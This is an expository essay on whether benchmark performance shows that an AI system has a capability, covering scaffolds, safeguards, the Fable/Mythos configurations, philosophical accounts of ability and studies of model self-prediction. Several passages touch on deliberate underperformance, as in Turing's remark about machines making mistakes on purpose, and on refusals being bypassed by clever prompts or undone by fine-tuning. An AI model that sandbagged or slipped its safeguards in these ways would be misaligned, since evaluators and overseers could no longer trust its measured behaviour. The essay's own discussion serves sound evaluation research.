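# Whether observed performance can establish that an AI system possesses a capability

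## What is claimed when an AI system is said to be able to do something

AI capability evaluation is the practice of finding out what an AI system can do, usually by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Developers rely on it when they advertise a new model and when they decide which safeguards the model needs, and governments and customers also base decisions on the published scores. Testers do not observe an ability directly, so they infer what a system could do on other occasions from whether it solves the problems they give it. The strength of that inference depends partly on what is being claimed. An everyday claim such as "this model can write software" does not specify which system is meant, what sort of software it can write, how reliably, or with what help.

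### Models, scaffolds and benchmarks

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, then trains it further to be an assistant that follows instructions.

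By itself, such a model only returns text. To let it run programs, search the web or work for hours on one job, engineers wrap it in software called a scaffold or harness. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give their students a formula in which an agentic language model (one that acts as well as talks) equals a language model plus a harness. The harness writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls outside tools and tracks the job's progress. It repeats these steps without human direction until the job is finished.

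A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a hundred sums such as 47 + 38, each marked right or wrong, would be a small benchmark.

### Performance, capability, propensity and self-report

Suppose a model takes that test and gets 97 of the hundred sums right. That score is its performance, meaning what it did on given tasks under given conditions. The conditions include the wording of the questions, whether the model had room to write out intermediate steps, and whether it had a calculator.

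A capability, or ability, is something a system can reliably do under some suitable conditions, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. A model that can add two-digit numbers still has that capability when nobody is asking it to add, and when it gives wrong answers because a user told it to play a careless schoolchild.

Propensity is how often a system does something in ordinary use. A model that scores 97 on an addition test might, when users paste in a restaurant bill and ask whether the total looks about right, add up only one bill in ten and give a plausible estimate for the rest. The difference between capability and propensity matters a great deal for harmful acts, because a model that can carry out such an act but almost never does poses a different problem from a model that does so often.

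Self-report is a system's output about its own abilities, chances of success or methods. A model may generate statements that it can add, that it expects to get 99 of the hundred right, and that it adds the units first and carries the one. Generating these statements is a kind of performance, but the statements may be false. The prediction of 99, for example, was wrong because the model scored 97.

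### Where the distinctions come from

The habit of judging machines by their behaviour goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One of his sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer, given after about thirty seconds, is 105621; the correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he writes later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, and so perform below its ability, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

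Linguistics supplied the terms for this gap. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it in actual situations. Speakers get distracted and forget how a sentence began. English grammar allows "the bill the waiter the owner hired wrote was wrong", but most people can't follow it on first hearing. Chomsky attributed such failures to limits of memory rather than gaps in the speaker's knowledge of grammar. Most people can work the sentence out if they see it on paper and have a minute to think. Competence in this sense is not quite the same as capability, because it is a state of knowledge rather than what a system can do. But in both cases, a wrong answer may mean that the knowledge or ability is missing, or that something interfered with its use.

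The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). People and machines often take what looks like the same test under unequal constraints. An image classifier receives every pixel exactly but must choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person sees less sharply and can give any answer. These constraints may exaggerate the difference between them when a classifier confidently labels an image that looks like static to people. In experiments by Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou, people who had to choose among the classifier's labels picked its answer more often than chance would predict. Firestone advised putting both under comparable limits, or fitting the task to each, before treating a difference in scores as a difference in competence. The same problem arises when a person adding in their head is compared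 with a model that writes out every carry.

### Which system has the ability

A claim that an AI system can do something needs to specify whether the system is the model alone or the model with its scaffold. For example, a model that is bad at sums can add when its scaffold includes a calculator, but still cannot add alone. Published scores often don't make clear which system the claim is about.

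The American company Anthropic offers an unusually clear case because it releases its strongest model under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results published with the September release, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with identical weights. Anyone may use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their November replacements.

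On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific jobs that a system does by typing commands into a computer, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two models have the same weights, so the five-point gap cannot come from a difference in what they learned. In a footnote that the software blogger paddo (2026) reproduced in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards had intervened. As paddo pointed out, the benchmark's subjects, such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs, do not include cybersecurity. The scores alone would be fairly weak evidence of a real difference, because each has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of up to two points, and if the runs were independent the gap is only about twice its own standard error. The difference is believable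 because the safeguards are a known mechanism that could produce it.

Both percentages are correct, but they describe different systems. Anthropic uses Mythos to show the model's underlying capabilities and Fable to show what the public will experience. Even Mythos is not quite the bare model. One passage of the system card describes it as having more permissive safeguards and another as having none, and the card also mentions a "helpful-only" version, made during training, that has no safeguards. Both Terminal-Bench scores came from the model running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming. The card's comparison figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 37.3%, came from a run in a different scaffold, OpenAI's Codex CLI, so the comparison is between combinations of model and scaffold.

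Safeguards can also switch the model partway through a test. When Fable's screening software flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer it instead. In one set of attacks on coding agents, run with tools from the security firm Gray Swan, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests addressed to Fable 5.1, according to the system card passages that paddo quotes. Those results therefore mostly measured Opus 4.8's resistance to attack rather than Fable's. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers of the earlier Fable 5 had to choose between a "pure" evaluation of the model alone and a "practical" one that included refusals and substitutions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw substitutions on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index and counted the substitute's answers, so its score combined the performance of both models.

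Some capability claims are about what a person could do with a model. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Evidence for such claims can include users' own reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on research problems. Of 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have done the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. These self-reported estimates are weaker evidence than results from a comparison group working without the model. A team of bacteriophage experts produced the highest-rated report, so the users' knowledge probably contributed. Anthropic also noted that some of the teams' difficulties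 might have come from the product and its tools rather than the model.

### Once, reliably, or under better conditions

Suppose a model gets a certain sum right half the time. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and the chance of five right answers is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. "The model solved it" could mean that it got at least one answer right or that it got all five right. One right answer in five may be enough where someone can easily check the answers, but a shop till needs to get all five right.

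An average score doesn't show whether a model solves some tasks reliably or every task some of the time. Fable 5.1 averaged 52.6% over ten trials per task on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of 70 tasks from scientific research. Anthropic found that a given model solves two-thirds of these tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so the average is closer to the share of tasks the model can do than to its reliability on any one of them.

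A single success can still be strong evidence of a capability if luck could not have produced it. Anthropic reports that its 5.2 model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to rewrite it so that a computer can check each step. A lucky guess can produce a correct sum but hardly a proof of this kind, so the result shows that the system could do the task in that set-up. Only further trials would support a claim about how often it would succeed with other proofs of similar size.

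Saying that a system could do a task under better conditions is a weaker claim than saying it does the task reliably, and is harder to pin down. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean the prompting, tools, computing budget or further training that bring out a system's best performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them. Earlier versions of Terminal-Bench were so sensitive to time limits and computer memory that version 4.0 lengthened the time limits and gave a few tasks more memory and processing power.

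More generous conditions do not always raise the score. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from Cognition, Fable 5.1 did best at a medium setting of reasoning effort. At higher settings it solved more problems correctly, but it also made more small, unrequested changes to other files, and the scoring rule treats any such change as a failure. Which conditions count as suitable therefore depends on what "can" means. An old philosophical proposal says that being able to do something means that one would do it if one tried, but this definition is incomplete.

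Claims of ability also differ in scope. A model may add correctly when the question reads "Calculate 47 + 38 =" and fail when the same numbers appear in words, or in a column on a scanned bill. Saying that it "can add two-digit numbers" then overstates an ability it has only in one setting. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat failure in one setting as the lack of a general ability. A pianist on a train without a piano still has the general ability to play. Fable is in a similar position when its safeguards interrupt a task, because it has the same weights that solve the task under the name of Mythos but cannot use them in that setting.

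### From a score to an ability

With a subject, a standard of reliability and a scope in place, the usual argument from a test result has three steps:

1. The system succeeded on these tasks.
2. The best explanation of its success is that it has the ability to do tasks of this kind.
3. So it has the broader ability that gives the test its name.

In the addition example, someone infers from 97 correct answers that the model can add two-digit numbers, and from that ability that it can do arithmetic.

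The record of a system's success can be wrong before anyone interprets it. Experts working for Anthropic had to correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a physics benchmark, because of ambiguities, missing information or typing errors. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the company found hidden tests that rejected valid programs because the tests were written around one particular solution. Errors can also favour the system, for instance when a tester reports the best of many runs as if it were typical.

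To conclude from a system's success that it can do tasks of that kind, one must rule out other explanations of the success. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists several in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025. One is contamination, where the test questions or their answers were in the training data. Even without an exact copy, a model may piece an answer together from similar questions, which Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. The test may also contain an accidental pattern that lets a system answer correctly without the ability in question. For example, there are only 90 × 90 = 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, so a model could in principle store every answer, and a perfect score on all of them would not show whether it was adding or looking the answers up. Mitchell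 adds that most studies report only accuracy and do not check whether a system gives the same answer twice, or copes with changes to the question that would not trouble a person.

A system may have the narrow ability a test measures but lack the broader one the test is named after. A hundred sums, for example, do not test long division or knowing which operation a word problem calls for, though both are part of arithmetic. Mitchell quotes a group of AI researchers who say that accurate solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems do not by themselves show expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the evidence that would justify the broader interpretation of a score. Mitchell argues that most AI benchmarks lack it because they predict real-world performance poorly.

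## What having a capability consists in

Defining a capability as something a system can reliably do under suitable conditions leaves open which conditions are suitable and how reliable the system has to be. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) avoids both questions by treating capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This makes capability observable and avoids assumptions about machine minds. But then a test can't really underestimate a system, because using a better prompt or a longer time limit counts as a different protocol, which measures a different capability. People who want to know what a model could do outside the test need a definition that allows test results to be wrong.

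### Success under some conditions

The simplest such account is that a system can do X if there are some conditions under which it reliably does X. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, call this the orthodox analysis and suggest that people in machine learning generally work with it. They take the model to be its core function, which scores each possible next piece of text. The prompt, the rule for choosing among high-scoring pieces, and any filters or tools count as conditions. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and propose counting whatever stays fixed across all of a model's evaluations as part of the model.

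The orthodox analysis accounts well for failure. If a model gets 47 + 38 wrong when it must answer at once, but right when it has room to write out the carry, then on this analysis it was able to add in both cases.

The orthodox analysis is too broad. Suppose a tester works out each sum beforehand and puts the answer in the prompt, so that for 47 + 38 the model receives the instruction "Output 85". A model that can only copy would then give the right answer to all 8,100 two-digit sums. The orthodox analysis counts this model as able to add, because there are conditions in which it reliably produces the sum. It also counts the model as able to prove any theorem whose proof fits in a prompt. A rule against putting answers in prompts would block this example, but it wouldn't explain why copying an answer doesn't count as adding.

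### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin set out three requirements for a better account, one of which is reliability. They imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of giving any answer that a good language model gives, but hardly anyone would say that it can write sonnets or do sums. Having an ability requires success over a range of tasks, though how much success depends on the ability. They note that people may worry about a model that produces hate speech in even one situation.

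An account of capability should also distinguish competence from performance, as Chomsky did for speakers of a language. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He keeps this ability when he is distracted or the lights are low, even if he performs worse. Similarly, a better prompt can raise a model's score without giving it a new ability.

Non-coincidence is the requirement that most undermines the orthodox analysis. Suppose Kevin sorts a whole collection correctly. He may have seen the same vases before and memorised which were forged, as a model may have memorised a contaminated benchmark. Or he may be sorting the vases by their condition, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be battered and the genuine vases well kept. Either way, he is reliable on this collection but might do badly on the next.

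A language model can answer a question correctly without using the capability the question is meant to test. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer will be correct, but it won't be evidence that the model can add. The same is true if the model is told to output a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to output 57.

Harding and Sharadin make an exception for complete coverage. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, they think it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries, because his memory would give the right answer for any vase. By the same reasoning, a model that had stored all 8,100 sums could add two-digit numbers, even if it only looked up the answers.

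### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin adapt an idea that goes back to David Hume and G. E. Moore, that people can do something if they would do it if they tried. On their version, a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across tasks whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at doing X. They call being directed at X "trying", but they don't mean that the model has intentions or a will. Under this definition, the copying model's correct answers don't bear on whether it can add, because the best explanation of its "85" is that it was repeating the prompt. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted the definition.

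Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for deciding whether an output was directed at a task X. The output should change when the input changes in ways that matter to X, and stay the same when it changes in ways that don't. For addition, changing 23 to 24 should change the output, but rewording "What is 23 + 34?" as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not.

| Set-up | Output when 23 becomes 24 | Output when the question is reworded | Directed at adding? |
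| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model that adds | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| A model told to output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | No, the numbers make no difference |
| A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 | Any number in the range | Any number in the range | No, the output varies when it should not |

A tester can check the rival explanation in the same way, by changing the 57 in the instruction to 61. If the model then outputs 61, it was following the instruction.

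An output can pass this test and still be wrong. A model that adds without carrying gives 75 for 47 + 38. Its answer changes to 76 when 47 becomes 48 and stays the same when the question is reworded. The wrong answer is a failed attempt at addition, so it is evidence that the model lacks the ability.

The two conditions are not quite enough. A model that multiplies whatever numbers it receives gets 2 + 2 right and meets both conditions, since its answer changes to 6 for 2 + 3 and doesn't depend on the wording. To tell it from a model that adds, a tester has to notice that addition gives 5 for 2 + 3 while multiplication gives 6. Harding and Sharadin make the general point that ruling out a rival explanation means finding inputs on which the rival and the ability give different outputs. They accept that this is sometimes impossible. In translation, almost any change to the text matters, so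 there are few irrelevant changes with which to test the second condition. No behavioural test can separate two abilities that produce the same outputs in all circumstances, so an investigator may have to look inside the model to distinguish them.

### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into a procedure:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and generate many tasks.
2. Choose several sets of conditions, such as different prompts.
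3. Run every task under each set.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. Conclude that the model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the tasks that remain. Otherwise conclude that it cannot.

Suppose a tester gives a model a hundred sums under each of three prompts. With a blunt prompt, 40 outputs pass the test for trying, and 30 of those are right. With a prompt that leaves room for working, 90 pass and 88 of those are right. With a prompt that includes the answers, all hundred outputs are right, but none passes the test for trying. The results from the second prompt show that the model can add. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have picked the third prompt as the best.

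A confused model often gives answers that shift with the wording, and step 4 discards these as non-attempts rather than counting them as failures. A model that is steady and correct on five sums and erratic on the other 95 would score five out of five. Harding and Sharadin reply that judgements of reliability should account for how many outputs were discarded, and that testers should be wary when a model attempts only a narrow range of tasks. That seems right, but the protocol then produces two numbers, the share of tasks the model attempted and its success rate on those, and the tester must decide how to combine them.

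The negative verdict in step 5 is also stronger than the procedure can support. A tester who finds no conditions in which the model succeeds has learned only that it failed in the conditions tested. By the definition, the model is unable to do X only if there are no conditions in which it would succeed.

In practice, a fair comparison between two models may need different prompts for each, because the same prompt can hinder one model and help another. Benchmark designers often hold the prompt fixed for fairness, but Harding and Sharadin would compare each model at its best. To exclude prompts that give the answer away, they rely on the test of whether the model is trying.

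### Systems that would succeed but cannot try

The oldest objection to defining ability by what would happen if someone tried is that some people can't try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives an example from Keith Lehrer, who imagines being so averse to red sugar balls, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, that he can't touch one. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't make that choice. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) discusses Betty, who is in a coma. She would raise her arm if she tried, because she would have to be awake to try. It is hard to accept that this means she can raise her arm now.

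The corresponding case for a language model involves reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between outputs. Developers use it to make models refuse requests for hate speech, among other things. Harding and Sharadin argue that in practice it changes how often a model tries to produce hate speech but not whether it succeeds when it tries, because cleverly worded prompts get around the refusals and a little further training undoes them. But suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could lead the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, even though it would be natural to say that the training had removed the ability.

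Philosophers have tried several repairs. Harding and Sharadin borrow one from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, who proposed in 2017 that someone can do X if some action is practically available to them and they would do X if they tried that action. In Lehrer's candy example, no available action ends with him holding the candy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "practically available" sounds like another way of saying "able to do". Harding and Sharadin can give the phrase a separate meaning for a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every string of text. An action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it. A model perfectly trained to avoid hate speech would have no available action that led to it.

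Michael Fara instead analyses an ability as a disposition to do something when one tries, just as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. He holds that nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions it can't be in. On this view, a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped, and Betty has no disposition to raise her arm when she tries. Randolph Clarke finds this implausible, because salt sealed in an unbreakable container is surely still soluble. Kadri Vihvelin treats an ability as a bundle of dispositions, which may include the dispositions to deliberate and to form intentions. Betty might have the disposition to raise her arm when she tries but lack others in the bundle. But as Vetter and Jaster reply, a coma could leave the mechanisms behind all these dispositions intact and only deprive them of input. Betty would then have the whole bundle and still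 be unable to add 279 and 315 in her head.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, offers the neatest solution. She counts an agent as able to do X if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do X. In the situations relevant to what Betty can do now, she is in a coma and intends nothing. Calculating the proportion would mean dividing by zero, so the condition fails. Harding and Sharadin's protocol could work the same way. If step 4 discards every output, the tester can't calculate a success rate and has no grounds for saying that the model can do X.

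### Safeguards and further training

Philosophers who study dispositions distinguish two ways to stop a fragile glass from breaking. Stuffing it with packaging masks its fragility without removing it. In a more fanciful case, called a fink, the glass turns to steel just before the blow lands, so it is no longer fragile when struck. A content filter that blocks every harmful output is a mask. According to Harding and Sharadin, the model keeps its general ability, but the combined system of model and filter lacks it. Having an older model answer some of the requests addressed to Claude Fable is closer to a fink, because the stronger weights are no longer in use when the older model answers.

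Clarke objects to this way of talking about people. If an obstacle outside someone's control would stop them whenever they tried to do something, then in an ordinary sense they can't do it, whatever general capacity they have. Both descriptions of a filtered model seem correct: the model has the capability, and the combined system lacks it. A customer who can reach the model only through the filter cares about the combined system, while a security team worried about theft cares about the weights, which a thief could run without the filter.

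Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, raises a harder problem because it changes the weights. If a model fails at a task but succeeds after a week of extra training, the training may have either revealed an ability or created one. Harding and Sharadin treat the tuned model as a new model, so its success is direct evidence only about the tuned model. But they allow that if the extra training was very small compared with the original training, this success is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. The amount of training needed might then measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

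Some experimental evidence suggests that fine-tuning often hides abilities rather than removing them. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes a "wrapper" that fine-tuning puts around what a model learned earlier. When the experimenters removed the wrapper, or trained the model to forget it, the model again performed well on its original task. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) reports partly reversing fine-tuning without changing the weights, by using a soft prompt, which is a trained string of numbers placed before the ordinary input. The length of soft prompt a task needs is a rough measure of how accessible the ability is. A very short one was enough to get a small model to repeat a single piece of text, while chess performance was still improving with soft prompts hundreds of tokens long.

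The chess result is harder to interpret than the repetition result. A long soft prompt is produced by training and can carry information about chess, so the prompt may account for part of the success. The interpretation seems to depend on how much the tester puts in compared with what comes out. If ten worked sums in a prompt lead a model to solve thousands of others, the examples can't have supplied the answers, and the model must have relied mostly on what it had already learned.

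### Dispositions and success rates

A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she tried, but she can make putts like that. Fara's and Vihvelin's accounts, which treat abilities as dispositions, avoid this problem because something can have a disposition and occasionally fail to manifest it. But a disposition has to be fairly reliable, and as Vetter and Jaster point out, some abilities don't. Usain Bolt had the ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he almost always ran slower when he tried.

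Jaster's account handles both cases by letting the required proportion of successes vary. Being able to sink an easy putt requires a high success rate, while being able to set a world record requires only a very low one. In the addition example, the success rate covers all the relevant sums and wordings, including those nobody has tried. The 97 right answers out of a hundred are a track record, which covers only what has happened but is evidence for that rate. Quality can count too. Where accuracy and verve both matter, a pianist who plays a piece often but badly may be less able than one who plays it well on fewer occasions.

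Some AI researchers also define capability as a success rate. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, separates three rates for a task that depends on earlier steps. Natural capability is how often the model succeeds unaided, intrinsic capability is how often it succeeds when given the correct results of the earlier steps, and resilience is how often it succeeds when given wrong ones. Suppose a model has to read prices from a photographed bill and add them up. If it gets 60% of the totals right unaided and 95% when given the prices, its weakness is probably in reading rather than adding. There are then two reasonable answers to whether the model can total a bill.

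A track record of any length can also mislead. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that reading a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what capability is. Most benchmarks average over questions, as if errors were random noise around a true level. Some educational tests use a richer model, with a "slip" probability for people who have the skill but answer wrongly, like the golfer, and a "guess" probability for people who lack it but answer correctly. Both approaches treat errors as random, but a language model's errors are often systematic and may depend on the phrasing of the question or the settings of the software. A benchmark usually has only one phrasing per question, so adding more questions in the same style won't reveal how the model performs under other phrasings.

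Jaster's account and Harding and Sharadin's both consider only cases in which the agent or model is trying, but they differ over the conditions in which it must succeed. If a model adds reliably with one prompt out of fifty, it is able to add under Harding and Sharadin's definition. Under Jaster's, it depends on which situations are relevant. The other 49 prompts matter to a company whose customers will type what they like, but not to an engineer who will write the prompt.

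### "It did X, so it can do X"

This may seem overcomplicated to someone who has just watched a system perform a task, since it seems the system must be able to do what it just did.

Mandelkern's *Chance, Ability, and Control* (2024) gives the best defence of the view that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it on that occasion. In his example, Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in every thousand throws, will throw a dart at three o'clock. People tend to put the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye with that throw at 0.1%. If being able to do something required control over it, the answer should be zero, because everyone knows that Susie has no control over where her darts land. It also sounds contradictory to say that she might try and succeed but can't do it.

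He limits the conclusion to specific abilities, which are abilities to do a particular thing at a particular time. He says that one bullseye does not show that Susie can hit bullseyes in general. Jaster agrees that a fluke shows only an ability relative to the exact circumstances. Claims about what an AI system can do are nearly always general, because people want to know what it will do for them in the future. A single success is evidence for such a claim but does not prove it.

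A single success may be very good evidence of a capability. Suppose a stranger is either a thrower like Susie, who hits the bullseye on one throw in a thousand, or a good player who hits it half the time. The stranger throws once and hits it. A good player is 500 times as likely to do so (0.5 divided by 0.001), so unless good players are very rare, the stranger is probably one of them. But suppose the stranger threw a thousand darts and you saw a video of only one hit. Susie would get at least one bullseye in a thousand throws with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a good player would almost certainly get one. A good player is then only about 1.6 times as likely to produce such a video, so it is very weak evidence. An impressive AI output is similarly weak evidence if the person who posted it doesn't say how many others they discarded.

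The philosopher Anthony Kenny thinks that for a few feats, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls, one performance may be enough to establish the ability.

### How much repeated attempts can show

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and about an 87% chance in a hundred.

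The 87% figure supports the claim that the model will usually produce at least one correct solution in a hundred attempts. A user who asks once will still get a wrong answer 49 times out of 50, so the figure doesn't support the claim that the model can solve the problem when asked. A correct solution is also of little use unless someone can recognise it. If a computer can check each answer, as with a formal proof, the 87% success rate belongs to the model and checker together. Without a checker, a user who picks one of the hundred answers at random has a 2% chance of being right. The relative gap between one attempt and a hundred checked attempts widens when a job has several steps. With three steps of this difficulty, the chance of completing the job is 0.02³, or eight in a million, with one attempt at each step, and about 65% with a hundred checked attempts at each.

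Taken alone, the formula would also credit UNIFORM with abilities. Suppose UNIFORM's vocabulary has 50,000 pieces of text, one of which is "57". It answers 23 + 34 correctly once in 50,000 tries on average, and 50,000 tries give it a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. A checker would find that answer, but this would not show that UNIFORM can add. A model that answers correctly 2% of the time is right a thousand times as often as UNIFORM, which suggests that something in the model favours that answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, however, 2% is far below the 25% expected from guessing.

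The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every problem. A model that always solves the same two problems in a hundred and never solves the rest would also average 2%, but giving it a hundred attempts at each problem would not raise its score. Any variation in p between problems lowers the expected share solved, so 87% is the highest expected share for a benchmark average of 2%. Systematic errors of the kind Jo and Wilson describe make such variation likely.

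Whether a success rate of 2% amounts to an ability depends on how easily one can try again after failing. It is plenty for someone trying to break into a computer, who can see at once whether an attack has worked and can try again for a few pence. If every attempt takes months in a laboratory, there may be time for only two, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 4%.

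## What a system's own account of its abilities is worth

Repeated attempts cost time and money, while asking a system what it can do costs almost nothing. A chat model will usually answer such a question fluently, and will give a percentage if the user wants one. The argument for preferring a demonstration is short:

1. A statement about an ability is one of the model's outputs, and training shapes it as it shapes every other output.
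2. Such a statement is evidence of the ability only if statements of that kind tend to go with success.
3. So to find out what the statements are worth, someone has to compare them with performance.

The first premise is true but proves less than it seems to, because training also shapes a model's answer of 85 to the question 47 + 38. Unlike a correct sum, though, the sentence "I can add" is not itself an instance of adding. A model could learn that sentence from text about other AI systems without being able to add, and a developer could train a model to deny that it can add without changing its arithmetic. The sentence may still be true, but nobody should assume that the model produces it because it has the ability.

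If a model answers "yes" whenever a user asks whether it can do something, its "yes" is no evidence that it can. If it instead answers "yes" for 90% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't, a "yes" is three times as likely for a task it can do. If the probability that it can do a task was 50% before it answered, a "yes" raises that to 75%.

People sometimes accept claims of ability without a test. Most people believe a stranger who says she can swim, because they have met many swimmers and have seen that such claims usually match performance. There may be no such comparison for a new language model, even if there is one for earlier models, because a different training process can produce different statements.

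The conclusion doesn't require a test of every claim. A sample is enough, provided the remaining tasks are like those in the sample.

### Overconfidence and discrimination

Most studies ask the model for the probability that it will solve a given task. Overconfidence is the average estimate minus the actual success rate. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate the tasks the model solves from those it doesn't. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

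Suppose three models each try four sums, and each gets two right and two wrong.

| Model | Estimates for the two solved sums | Estimates for the two unsolved sums | Overconfidence | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95%, 90% | 85%, 80% | 37.5 points | 1 |
| B | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 40%, 40% | 60%, 60% | 0 | 0 |

Model A greatly overestimates its score, but its estimates are higher for the sums it gets right than for those it gets wrong. Model B predicts its total exactly, but its estimates don't show which answers to trust. Model C also gets its total right, but anyone who relied on its higher estimates would pick wrong answers every time.

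Some studies also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and a model that always estimates 50% scores 0.25. Model A does worse than that, scoring 0.34, even though its ranking is perfect.

### Predictions about programming tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the newest being GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. For each task, they told the model not to solve it, warned that a later failure would have very serious consequences, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. The model attempted the task separately from giving this estimate.

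Several of these models can do hidden reasoning before they reply. Barkan and colleagues set the budget for this reasoning to zero, because a model allowed to reason could have solved the whole task before predicting whether it would succeed. The results therefore describe those models without one of their main strengths.

Every model was overconfident, but most discriminated better than chance (AUROC above 0.5). Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either. Even so, most Claude models discriminated less well than several of the Llama and GPT models.

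In the second experiment, also without hidden reasoning, a model received nine contract offers in a row. Each contract paid $1 for solving a task and charged $1 for a wrong solution. For each offer, the model gave an estimate and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned the result before the next offer. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting everything earned nothing on average, while perfect choices would have earned 50 cents per contract. The experiment had 512 sequences, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

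All the models kept overestimating their chances after repeated failures. GPT 4.1 barely changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. Declining offers at random would have left its average profit at zero, so its estimates must already have contained some information about which tasks it would solve. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more with experience. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

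Each model's decisions were consistent with its estimates. It mostly accepted contracts when its estimate was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. Barkan and colleagues take this as support for the view that models reliably report the confidence that guides their decisions. The support is weaker than it looks, because each model had to write its estimate just before its decision in the same reply, so the written number could have influenced the decision.

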